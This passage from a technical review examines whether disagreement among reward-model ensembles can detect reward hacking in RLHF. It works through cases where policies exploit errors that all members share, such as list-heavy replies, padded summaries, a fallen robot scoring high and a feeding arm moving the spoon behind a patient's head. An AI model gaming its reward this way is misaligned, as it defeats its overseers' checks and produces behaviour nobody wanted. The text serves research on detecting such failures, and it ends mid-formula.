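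The differences showed up once the reward models began to select text. In one experiment, a language model wrote several summaries of the same post, and one reward model chose its favourite. The other reward models then scored that summary. These are the average scores for Reddit summaries with the largest reward models:

| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining |
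|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The scores diverged further when there were more summaries to choose from. The gap between the first and last columns of scores grew from 0.15 with two summaries to 0.53 with 64. With 64 summaries, two reward models with different pretraining gave the same summary the highest score 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

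Some of this divergence would appear even if none of the summaries were unfamiliar. The summary that a reward model scores highest is likely to be one it overrates, so other models will usually score it lower. The 64 summaries all came from the same policy, and choosing from more of them only made it easier to find one that the model overrated.

Reinforcement learning tests this more directly because it changes the policy itself. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each test post from the current policy every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, and fell most when the penalty for departing from the original policy was weak. Agreement was also considerably lower between reward models with different pretraining.

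This is good evidence that disagreement rises as behaviour moves away from the labelled data. It isn't conclusive, because a policy's summaries often become more alike during training, and five similar summaries are harder to rank consistently. Still, a novelty flag relies on this pattern, and comparing rankings keeps differences in the reward models' zero points from counting as disagreement.

If disagreement also shows which summaries the models have overrated, penalising it by subtracting the standard deviation from the average score should lead to better choices. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this when choosing among 64 Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge. The chosen summaries beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 90.0% with the average of five that had different pretraining, and 89.5% with the standard deviation subtracted from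 that average. Averaging clearly helped, but subtracting the standard deviation added nothing useful, except for a very slight improvement with the smallest reward models.

### Five changes that no member objected to

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing that the ensemble had failed to prevent, and found five:

- In the chat task, replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, and after training the share was roughly 50%.
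- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles became shorter.
- The news summaries also left out more of the numbers.

To see whether the members disagreed about these changes, the researchers trained one policy on the ensemble's average and others on individual members. The policies changed in the same direction. For example, lists reached about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. The researchers concluded that every member treated these changes as improvements, even though the members had different pretraining.

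The preference data explain the longer summaries better than they explain the lists. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward models exaggerated that preference. Raters showed no preference for lists, which were as common among rejected replies as among preferred ones. In both cases, the policies ended up producing text far outside the data, where the reward models apparently all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

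A disagreement flag would probably miss much of this. The miss rate is unknown because Eisenstein and colleagues didn't set a threshold and count the flags. Members can agree that lists are good but disagree about how good a particular list is, so a flag might still catch some cases. In one of the paper's examples, though, every member gave a high score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user.

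Ensemble members from different developers may still make the same errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on grade-school mathematics using the average verdict of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising. As Afrin and Shihab point out, using different seeds or base models doesn't guarantee that members will make different errors on the outputs the model learns to produce. However, a rising average doesn't prove that all four evaluators were fooled, because a few inflated scores can outweigh a sound one. Some of these failures might therefore have shown up as disagreement among the evaluators.

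### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

If the members can agree about something none of them has learned to judge, it makes sense to measure how unfamiliar the input is without using their scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this with the internal representation that a single reward model computes for each reply. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reply lies from the centre of a set of ordinary replies and gives more weight to directions in which those replies vary little. Replies that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently outliers, while normal replies from the same trained policy stayed close to the ordinary ones.

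This approach could catch the forward dive, because the distance doesn't depend on whether the members agree about the score. It can't catch the limp, because that behaviour is familiar. Distance isn't always the better detector. In the spacecraft tests, a Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.720 for disagreement. How well distance works probably depends a lot on whether it is calculated from raw measurements or from features that the reward model has learned. Flagging behaviour when either signal is high would catch more, but the combined false-alarm rate could be as much as 10% if each signal had a rate of 5%.

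Disagreement can rise as replies move closer to the reward models' training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* trained a language model on human preferences with three strengths of penalty for straying from its starting point. It then trained each version further on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average of three reward models as the reward. With a stronger penalty, the replies were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, at a distance of about 0.163 compared with 0.175 for the weakest. But average disagreement rose from 1.80 with the weakest penalty to 2.03 with the middle one and 2.09 with the strongest.

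Taken at face value, this means that the reward models disagreed more about more familiar replies, but the evidence is thin. The differences are small, and three values fall into a perfect rising or falling order by chance one time in three. The distances also describe the models before the further training, while the disagreement was measured during it. The paper's introduction and conclusion attribute the disagreement to replies far from the training data, which is the opposite of what it measured. Raw standard deviations can also rise because the reward models have different zero points for different prompts. The result is a reason not to treat disagreement as a measure of distance from the training data, but it doesn't show that familiar replies generally cause more disagreement.

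## Why can all the models be wrong together?

An error that raises every member's score by the same amount leaves the differences between the scores unchanged, so disagreement can't reveal it.

### Shared and individual errors

Take a piece of behaviour $x$ with true reward $r(x)$, and write member $i$'s score as

$$\hat r_i(x) = r(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon_i(x).$$

The shared error $b$ is the same for every member. The individual error $\varepsilon_i$ differs from member to member, averages zero and has variance $s^2$. If the individual errors are independent, a member's expected squared error is

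$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r_i - r)^2\big] = b^2 + s^2 .$$

The variance of the members' scores estimates only $s^2$, the variance of their individual errors, because the shared error $b$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Averaging $m$ members reduces the expected squared error to $b^2 + s^2/m$, so even an ensemble of a million would be wrong by about $b$.

Suppose that in the labelled clips, fast robots were always upright, and the human preferred them to slow ones. The robot then falls over and finds a way to move fast on the ground. Three reward models score this at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, but the true reward is −1. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.10, while their average is wrong by 2.0, which is 20 times as much.

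An exact identity holds for any set of scores, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) sets out:

$$\frac1m\sum_i(\hat r_i-r)^2 \;=\; (\bar r-r)^2 \;+\; \frac1m\sum_i(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2 .$$

For the fallen robot, this gives 4.0067 = 4 + 0.0067, so disagreement accounts for one part in 600 of the members' average squared error. The last term, the disagreement, doesn't depend on the true reward. If the human had liked fast, fallen robots and the true reward were +1, the disagreement would be the same, but the average score would be exactly right.

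*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that this identity is equivalent to the standard split of error into bias and variance, with the average taken over a few trained models instead of every model that training could produce. Which mistakes the models share therefore depends on how they are made. A new model with a different design or different data may not make the same mistake as the others, and the models then disagree.

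### A feature that never varied

The labels in the example never separated speed from posture. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure with a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient. In most of the training clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the trained arm moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

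The usual checks didn't reveal the mistake, since the reward model picked the better clip in 97.6% of unseen test pairs. But it gave the faulty arm a total reward of 277, when the true total was −27, and gave an arm trained on the true reward 124, when the true total was 129. Tien and colleagues didn't measure disagreement, but other networks trained on the same clips could easily have made the same mistake.

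Whether adding reward models to the ensemble would help depends on how easy the competing features are to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data with one simple but unreliable feature and many complex, perfectly reliable ones. Every network relied only on the simple feature and misclassified the same cases, so ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75% accuracy. When all the features were equally simple, different networks relied on different features, and an ensemble of 10 improved accuracy by about 20%. If speed is easier to learn than posture, any added reward models will probably rely on speed too.

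More varied members can help if the variety is deliberate. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained several outputs of one network to fit the same labels while making unrelated predictions on unlabelled examples from a new setting. They then labelled a few of the examples on which the outputs differed most and kept the output that did best. In tests where the original labelled data never separated the misleading feature from the right one, this method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. For the robot, the method would need some unlabelled clips of fast, fallen robots.

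More labels help only if they cover the missing combination. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, the feeding arm's success rate rose from 6% to 60%, still far below the 99% of an arm trained on the true reward. On two other tasks, reaching for a target and scratching an itch, success never exceeded 10%. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) instead trains several agents on one reward model and gives them a bonus for being distinguishable from each other, so that the human sees a wider range of clips.

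### Networks that extrapolate alike

Members of an ensemble can share an error even where the labels are consistent with many answers, because similar networks tend to generalise in similar ways. Networks built from ReLU units, which are common, are piecewise linear, so their output continues in a straight line far enough from the data. If all the members have learned that reward rises towards the edge of the data, they may all predict that it keeps rising beyond that edge, as ReQueST's reward model did past the goal. Shared pretraining makes the members' predictions even more similar.

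Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from their training data, and training a policy can move its outputs there. Eisenstein and colleagues give this as the reason their ensembles missed reward hacks.

In simulated control tasks, Driss and colleagues gave each of several agents its own reward model from a standard ensemble. The models should have represented different views of what the human might want, but in a navigation task they were very similar, and the agents' paths largely overlapped. The method performed much like QPA, which has only one reward model. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) also warns that ensemble members can converge to similar predictions over time, and its method reinitialises the worst of them before each retraining.

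More members of the same kind soon stop helping. If the errors of any two members have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ members are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judge which of two replies is better. For ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, the correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. Adding a second copy of one judge, trained with a different random seed, was worth only 0.11 of a judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise reports that adding judges beyond five brought negligible benefit.

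An ensemble helps more when its members are more varied, but it's hard to tell in advance which models will make different mistakes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker, open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so less correlated errors don't guarantee better answers.

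More labels help if they cover the kinds of behaviour on which the ensemble's members are extrapolating, but some functions are hard for these networks to learn even with such labels. On the itch-scratching task, neither more labels nor larger networks produced a robot that could scratch, although the reward model's inputs contained all the information it needed. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had happened.

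### Raters with the same bias

Raters who watch a robot only from the front can miss a dragging foot. If they overrate the gait by some amount $g$, collecting more of their answers brings every model closer to $r+g$, where $r$ is the true reward, so the disagreement shrinks while the error stays at $g$. Adding more models, or more varied ones, doesn't help, because any model that fits the answers well reproduces the bias. Correcting it takes labels from a side view or from raters who make different mistakes.

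Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of flawed rater. One chose with some randomness, one gave less weight to the early part of each clip, one skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and one reversed a tenth of the answers. The reward models still predicted test answers well, but the policies trained on them got much worse. Reward models trained on answers from the random and skipping raters were at least as accurate on the test as those trained on a perfect rater's answers. In one comparison, a larger set of labels with the same share of random mistakes, just under 3%, led to a worse policy, even though such mistakes should average out with enough labels.

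### A reward that depends on something hidden

In another version of the feeding task, the reward model's input left out the food. The arm learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the input included the food. An arm trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed the reward model, not the arm.

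Suppose a full spoon at the mouth is worth +1, an empty one is worth −1, and half the clips show each. The reward model's inputs are identical in both cases, so every member of the ensemble learns a score of about 0. The members agree, but each score is wrong by about 1. More labels only make the estimate of this average more precise, and additional members learn the same average. More varied members would help only if some received a different input, such as a camera image of the spoon.

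### Why optimisation makes it worse

A shared error does little harm if the robot rarely does the thing that the members misjudge, but reinforcement learning makes overrated behaviour common. Subtracting the disagreement from the average score is supposed to prevent this. In this invented example, the robot can adopt one of three new behaviours:

| Behaviour | Members' scores | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus standard deviation | True reward |
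|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways roll | 2.2, 0.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.38 | −1.0 |
| Fast but fallen | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.92 | −1.0 |
| New upright gait | 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.9 |

A policy trained on the members' average score learns the sideways roll. Penalising disagreement removes the roll's advantage, but the policy then learns to move fast on the ground, which is just as bad. All the members mistakenly score this movement highly, so the penalty barely lowers its score. The penalty does lower the score of the upright gait, the only good choice, because the gait is unfamiliar and the members disagree about it. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a list-ranking system with a similar penalty, acknowledges that its method doesn't correct a bias shared by all the members.

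The longer the policy trains, the more chances it has to find a state that all the reward models overrate. That is how all the models came to reward the five changes in writing that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Penalising unfamiliar behaviour directly doesn't reliably prevent this either. Tien and colleagues trained a network to tell the policy's behaviour from the labelled behaviour and subtracted a penalty based on its output. The policy learned to exploit the penalty too, and its performance got even worse.

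### A covariance analysis

Afrin and Shihab worked out in 2026 how much a search can gain from shared errors. They studied judges that score written replies, but the algebra applies to any ensemble. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one member's error across the candidate replies, and $\rho$ the average correlation between two members' errors. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average})=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1m+\frac{m-1}{m}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2\,\frac{m-1}{m}(1-\rho),$$

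where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores. The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$. With four members, $\sigma^2=1$ and uncorrelated errors, they are 0.25 and 0.75. With a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.925 and 0.075. Disagreement has fallen tenfold while the average has become much less reliable. So when members' errors are of a given size, low disagreement is a bad sign.

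Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared error. If you add any amount $h$ to the true reward of a reply and subtract $h$ from every member's error, the scores don't change. The scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 fit a true reward of 1 with errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, but also a true reward of −1 with errors of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. To tell these two cases apart, you need evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

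Their main guarantee covers a program that generates $K$ replies and picks the one with the highest average score. Apart from any offset that applies equally to all replies to a prompt, the winner's score overstates its quality by an expected

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

at most, where $v$ bounds the variance of the average's error. The winner's expected shortfall in quality compared with the best of the $K$ replies is at most twice that. With 32 replies, the limit on overstatement is 1.3 for the four uncorrelated members and 2.5 for the highly correlated ones, measured in standard deviations of one member's error. The limit grows slowly with $K$, which is reassuring for a search of this kind.

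The guarantee assumes that the members' scores are on a common scale, and that very large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve. If the search depends on earlier scores, the errors must still average zero and stay within the same limits, given all the search's results so far. Afrin and Shihab point out that repeated policy training can break this condition, because it moves the policy to where the scores are wrong. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that trains on its reward models.

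In practice, $v$ is also hard to measure, because it requires an outside measure of quality, and noise in that measure looks like a shared error. Using two outside measures with unrelated errors solves this in theory, and it worked in a simulation. On grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the answers, the resulting guarantee was too loose to be informative in all 855 cases tried. With 80 pairs of replies, the allowance for sampling error far exceeded the variance being measured. A useful guarantee would need an estimated 100,000 pairs.

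### Reaching the errors that members share

Much of the error is individual, so the case against disagreement is easy to overstate. In the simple model above, $\rho$ is the shared fraction of the error variance. If the correlations Hossain and colleagues measured are a fair guide to $\rho$, about 80% of the variance was individual for the open-weight judges and 44% for the three leading ones. Averaging reduces the individual part, as it did in McKinney and colleagues' grid world. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Penalising disagreement as well brought no reliable further gain.

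Queries chosen for high predicted reward, like ReQueST's, can find some of the errors that all the models share, because they don't depend on disagreement. Suppose all three members of an ensemble predict a 95% chance that the human will prefer the fallen robot to an ordinary walk. The variance is zero, so a ranking by disagreement puts the pair last. But if the human picks the walk, the answer corrects every member by an amount proportional to 0.95, which few other comparisons would match.

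Random audits, in which a human checks a random sample of the current policy's behaviour, don't depend on the reward models' scores. If 5% of the behaviour exploits a shared error, 60 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one example. If only 1% does, about 300 checks are needed for the same chance. Optimisation tends to make an exploit more common, and so easier for audits to find, but audits can easily miss a rare disaster. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes that a panel of judges shares.

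The auditor has to notice what the original raters missed, so an audit from the same front view would also miss the dragging foot. Finding a shared error doesn't always lead to a fix. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of further training. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, added comparisons involving those trajectories to the training data, and trained the reward model and policy further. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. If the network keeps learning the wrong feature or can't observe the right one, the designers have to change its inputs or design.

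## Which ways of building the ensemble give a better signal?

Reward models trained for the same task disagree only where differences in their training lead them to. Experimenters can vary the starting weights, the labels, the pretraining or the form of the model. These choices differ greatly in cost, and they affect whether the models disagree where labels are missing or somewhere less useful.

### Random starting weights

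The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train each member on the same labels but from different random starting weights, usually with the labels in a different order. This requires one full training run per member.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that an ensemble can fail completely if its members differ only in their starting weights. In linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so every member reaches the same weights. Their disagreement is then zero even on inputs far from any training data.

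Without the penalty, and with more weights than data points, the members do end up different, but the size of the difference is arbitrary. Young shows that the variance of their predictions on an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\|Px\|^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of the input about which the training data carry no information, and $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights. The correct Bayesian variance is $\tau^2\|Px\|^2$, where $\tau$ is the scale of weights that was plausible before any data arrived. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the variance is a hundred times too small.

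Neural networks have many good solutions, so different starting weights do produce some variety. Joint predictions, which cover several answers at once, can test whether that variety is useful because they depend on how the members disagree as well as on their average. Suppose two ensembles predict a human's answers to two similar comparisons, each between a belly slide and a walk. In the first ensemble, every member gives the slide a 50% chance of being preferred in each comparison. In the second, half the members give it 95% in each and the other half give it 5%. Both ensembles average 50% on each comparison, so no score for single predictions can separate them. But the first implies a 50% chance that the human's two answers will match, and the second implies about 90%, so a score for joint predictions can separate them.

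On artificial classification problems, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that no ensemble was significantly better than one network at single predictions. On joint predictions, an ensemble whose members differed only in their random starting weights was somewhat better than one network, and the more elaborate ensembles described below were better still.

Giving ensemble members different random starting weights sometimes produces very little variety. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested this in networks that process linked data, such as road maps. The members converged to very similar predictions, even on inputs unlike the training data, where their errors grew.

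Larger ensemble members may give a weaker signal. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proves that when each member is itself an average of many models, disagreement between members shrinks to zero as the number of models averaged grows. If each member averages 100 independent models, the variance between members is a hundredth of the variance between single models. A large network may behave a little like such an average. However, Gleave and Irving's larger reward models gave a slightly better signal, so size isn't always a disadvantage.

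### Different labels for each member

Bootstrapping, the resampling of labels that Christiano and colleagues used, adds almost no computation, but each member misses about 37% of the labels.

The benefit of bootstrapping depends on how noise varies across comparisons. Suppose ten raters compare two gaits and six prefer the first. If each ensemble member gets its own resample of those ten answers, the share preferring the first gait varies between members with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If all ten raters had preferred the first gait, the share would be 100% in every resample. Bootstrapping therefore creates more disagreement where the answers are inconsistent and the sample may have misled the model.

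Dwaracherla and colleagues tested bootstrapping, in which each ensemble member trains on a random subset of the data, on a standard image dataset. When they corrupted a quarter of the labels in half the classes, leaving out 10% or 25% of the data for each member clearly improved joint predictions. On the original, cleaner labels, bootstrapping gave no benefit over a well-tuned ensemble without it, and leaving out half the data made predictions worse.

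Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from bootstrapping language reward models, although human preferences should suit the method. People are consistent when they compare a walk with a fall, but inconsistent when they compare two similar strides. With few labels, the data each model loses through resampling may cancel much of the gain.

### More members, or separate pretraining

Adding more members of the same kind gives a more accurate estimate of their spread but doesn't make them differ in new ways. If the members' scores follow a bell curve, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation is 46% with 3 members, 34% with 5, 16% with 20 and 7% with 100. Going from 3 members to 20 therefore helps a lot, and adding more after that helps less.

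In practice, adding members to an ensemble improves it irregularly. In a simulated control test, Zhou and Biyik measured the probability that ensembles assigned to the teacher's answers on unseen comparisons. The typical probability was 60% with 5 members, 62% with 75, 73% with 100 and 69% with 150. Each size was run only three times, so the jump at 100 could easily be chance.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that language reward models differ more when each is pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning seed changes, but the separately pretrained models still shared errors. Separate pretraining also takes by far the most compute, since every member needs its own base model. Most reward models for simulated robots are small networks trained from scratch, so they don't become similar by sharing a pretrained network, though models that judge camera images often do start from one.

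### Small heads and adapters

*POETS* (2026) says plain ensembles of large language models take too much computation to be practical. Ensemble members therefore usually share most of the network. A frozen language model turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each member is a small "head" that turns the embedding into a reward. The language model has to process each reply only once. If the embedding has 1,024 numbers, 20 heads with two layers of 128 units hold about 3 million weights, or half a percent of a 600-million-weight model.

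Small heads trained on the same data tend to become alike. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) therefore holds each head near its own random starting point. *RewardUQ* does the same by adding to each head's loss

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\big\|\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{start}}\big\|^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ are the head's weights, $d$ is their number and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The labels still pull the weights they affect towards similar predictions, while the other weights stay where they started and keep the heads different. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also use an ensemble of heads on a frozen network to choose which replies to compare.

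The heads all take the same embedding as input. If the embedding is nearly the same for an upright robot and a fallen one, no choice of head weights can separate the two.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let members differ throughout the network. The original weights stay frozen, and each member adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. At rank 16, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix needs about 33,000 new numbers instead of a million. This saves memory and training time, but each reply must pass through the whole network once per member.

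### Fixed random functions

Bootstrapping makes ensemble members differ only in their training data. If a robot has only received rewards of zero, every resampled dataset contains only zero rewards, and all members may learn to predict zero everywhere.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simple remedy. Each member's output is the sum of two networks,

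$$\hat r_i(x)=f_i(x)+c\,p_i(x),$$

where $f_i$ is trainable, $p_i$ is a random network that never changes, and $c$ sets the size of its contribution. Training adjusts $f_i$ until the sum fits the data.

Suppose the labels show that a stride is worth 1.0. Three random networks give the stride 0.5, −0.2 and −0.7, so the trainable parts learn 0.5, 1.2 and 1.7 to bring all three members' totals to 1.0. The belly slide has no labels, and the random networks give it −0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the trainable parts output the same values as they did for the stride, the members disagree about the slide, scoring it −0.4, 1.8 and 1.9.

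The disagreement can still disappear if the trainable parts learn to cancel the random functions everywhere. The disagreement also depends on $c$, which the experimenter has to choose. But Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with bell-curve noise, choosing the right $c$ and adding suitable random noise to the labels makes each ensemble member an exact sample from the correct Bayesian distribution.

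For linear models, pulling each member's weights towards a random starting point gives the same result as adding a random function to each member's output. In deep reinforcement learning, adding the random function worked significantly better. Osband and colleagues suggest this is because a network has many weights but few outputs, which makes sensible variety easier to specify in the outputs than in the weights. Their networks estimated long-run value from observed rewards, not from rewards learned from human comparisons.

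Dwaracherla and colleagues found that random functions greatly improved joint predictions on both artificial problems and photographs, and that they helped more in ensembles of 100 members than in ensembles of 10. The functions hardly helped on photographs with corrupted labels, possibly because the random networks suited that task poorly. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) also found random functions crucial for improving on plain ensembles. The type of random function matters too. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), a different design gave better-calibrated uncertainty on a small regression problem than either a plain ensemble or ordinary random networks.

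Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with reward models in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They attached 100 fixed random heads and 100 trainable heads to a reward model with 9 billion weights, which increased its size by well under 5%. For each prompt, a language model wrote 16 replies, and the program selected for judgement the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference, out of 120 possible pairs.

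With fewer than 20,000 labels, the language model did as well as one trained in the standard way on 200,000. Part of that gain came from updating the reward model and the language model continuously as labels arrived, but with the same continuous updates, choosing pairs by variance still did better than choosing them at random. This result is much more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's, perhaps because the candidates were fresh replies from the current policy. The labels came from a larger reward model simulating a human. Asghari and colleagues didn't try the same heads without random functions, so we don't know how much those functions contributed.

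### Four methods on one benchmark

Most papers on uncertain reward models try a single method. *RewardUQ* compares four on the same data:

- **Heads:** 20 small heads on a frozen language model, held near their starting points.
- **Adapters:** 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head.
- **Dropout:** one language model trained directly on preferences, with 20 random patterns of switched-off units just before its output layer. The reward is based on how much more probable the model makes a reply than it was before training.
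- **Bayesian linear head:** one linear head on a frozen language model, with a formula for the uncertainty in its weights.

Osband and colleagues proved that the dropout method gives the same spread whether the training data contain each example once or a thousand times, although a thousand consistent answers should leave much less uncertainty.

The researchers used two sets of base models, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout take more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion weights. They trained each method on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

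A prediction counts as confident if the uncertainty intervals for the two replies' rewards don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that are both confident and correct, and the confident-false rate is the share that are confident and wrong. With $w$ for the overall accuracy, the ranking score combines them as

$$\frac{\text{confident-true}}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{\text{confident-false}}{(1-w)+0.2w}.$$

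Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 comparisons and confident on 500 of those 800. It is also confident on 40 of the comparisons it gets wrong. Its score is 0.595 − 0.111 = 0.48. If the same model were confident about everything, it would score 0.40.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The base model mattered more than the method. The ensemble of heads and the Bayesian linear head both depend on frozen embeddings, and they did much better with Skywork models than with plain Qwen3. With plain Qwen3, both did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the language model. Some of Skywork's advantage may come from its millions of extra preference labels, but a project with access to such a model should probably start with it.

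The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, because larger models were more overconfident. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but the confident-false rate didn't fall as fast as the confident-true rate rose. The calibration error for predictions was mostly below 0.10 for every method. The intervals were also generally well calibrated, except that those from the ensemble of heads became sharply less reliable on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3.

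These intervals leave out the covariance between the two rewards, so a prediction can count as unconfident even if every ensemble member agrees on it. *RewardUQ* didn't use any of the methods to select comparisons or train a policy, and a method that does well on a fixed benchmark might do badly at either.

### Replacing the ensemble with one network

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, keeps one network and calculates how uncertain its weights are. Doing this for every weight is impractical, because 5,000 weights would need a table of 25 million numbers to record how their uncertainties are related. PreferenceEKF therefore works with 200 directions in which the weights can move:

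1. Train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, saving its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the weights changed. Any position $z$ along these directions gives a full set of weights, $\theta=Az+\theta_*$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions and $\theta_*$ is the network at the end of step 1.
3. Describe the uncertainty about $z$ by a bell curve in 200 dimensions.
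4. Draw 100 values of $z$, turn them into 100 reward models, and ask the human about the pair with the highest mutual information.
5. Update the bell curve with the answer, then return to step 4.

Step 5 uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter approximates the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate, so a formula can update the bell curve using only the latest answer. A deep ensemble usually has to retrain on all the answers so far.

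Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks with walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. A simulated teacher, which made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons, answered 60 queries per run. Averaged over the learning process, PreferenceEKF predicted unseen answers better than a five-member ensemble, by 0.05 on a normalised scale ($p<0.001$). It still predicted better when it also used only five sampled models. It took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the ensemble's time. When the ensemble was limited to the same amount of computation per update as PreferenceEKF, it failed to learn the preferences.

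PreferenceEKF probably did better than the deep ensemble because it learned more from each label, not because it chose better queries. Even with random queries, it outperformed the ensemble with queries chosen by mutual information. Choosing queries improved PreferenceEKF by only 0.01 over random selection, which wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.077$), while choosing them by mutual information improved the ensemble by 0.12 ($p<0.001$).

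PreferenceEKF and the ensemble were closer on calibration. Each did better on one of the two measures, but this comparison covered only one task with three runs. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods led to similar behaviour. With labels from several real people, no method predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the raters had different preferences, which a single bell curve can't represent. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for very large reward models.

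### Uncertainty that grows with distance

A Gaussian process guarantees what an ensemble only makes likely, that uncertainty rises away from the data. It starts with the same variance everywhere, say 1, and each label reduces the variance nearby. With one rated example at distance $d$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the remaining variance under the usual formula is

$$1-\frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.1}.$$

This gives 0.09 at the example, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. Training cannot change that pattern. An ensemble has no such rule, so its members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. But the exact calculation becomes slow for large datasets because its running time grows with the cube of the number of labels.

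The Bayesian linear head applies a similar idea to a large network. If $z$ is the embedding of a piece of behaviour, its uncertainty in *RewardUQ* is

$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top,$$

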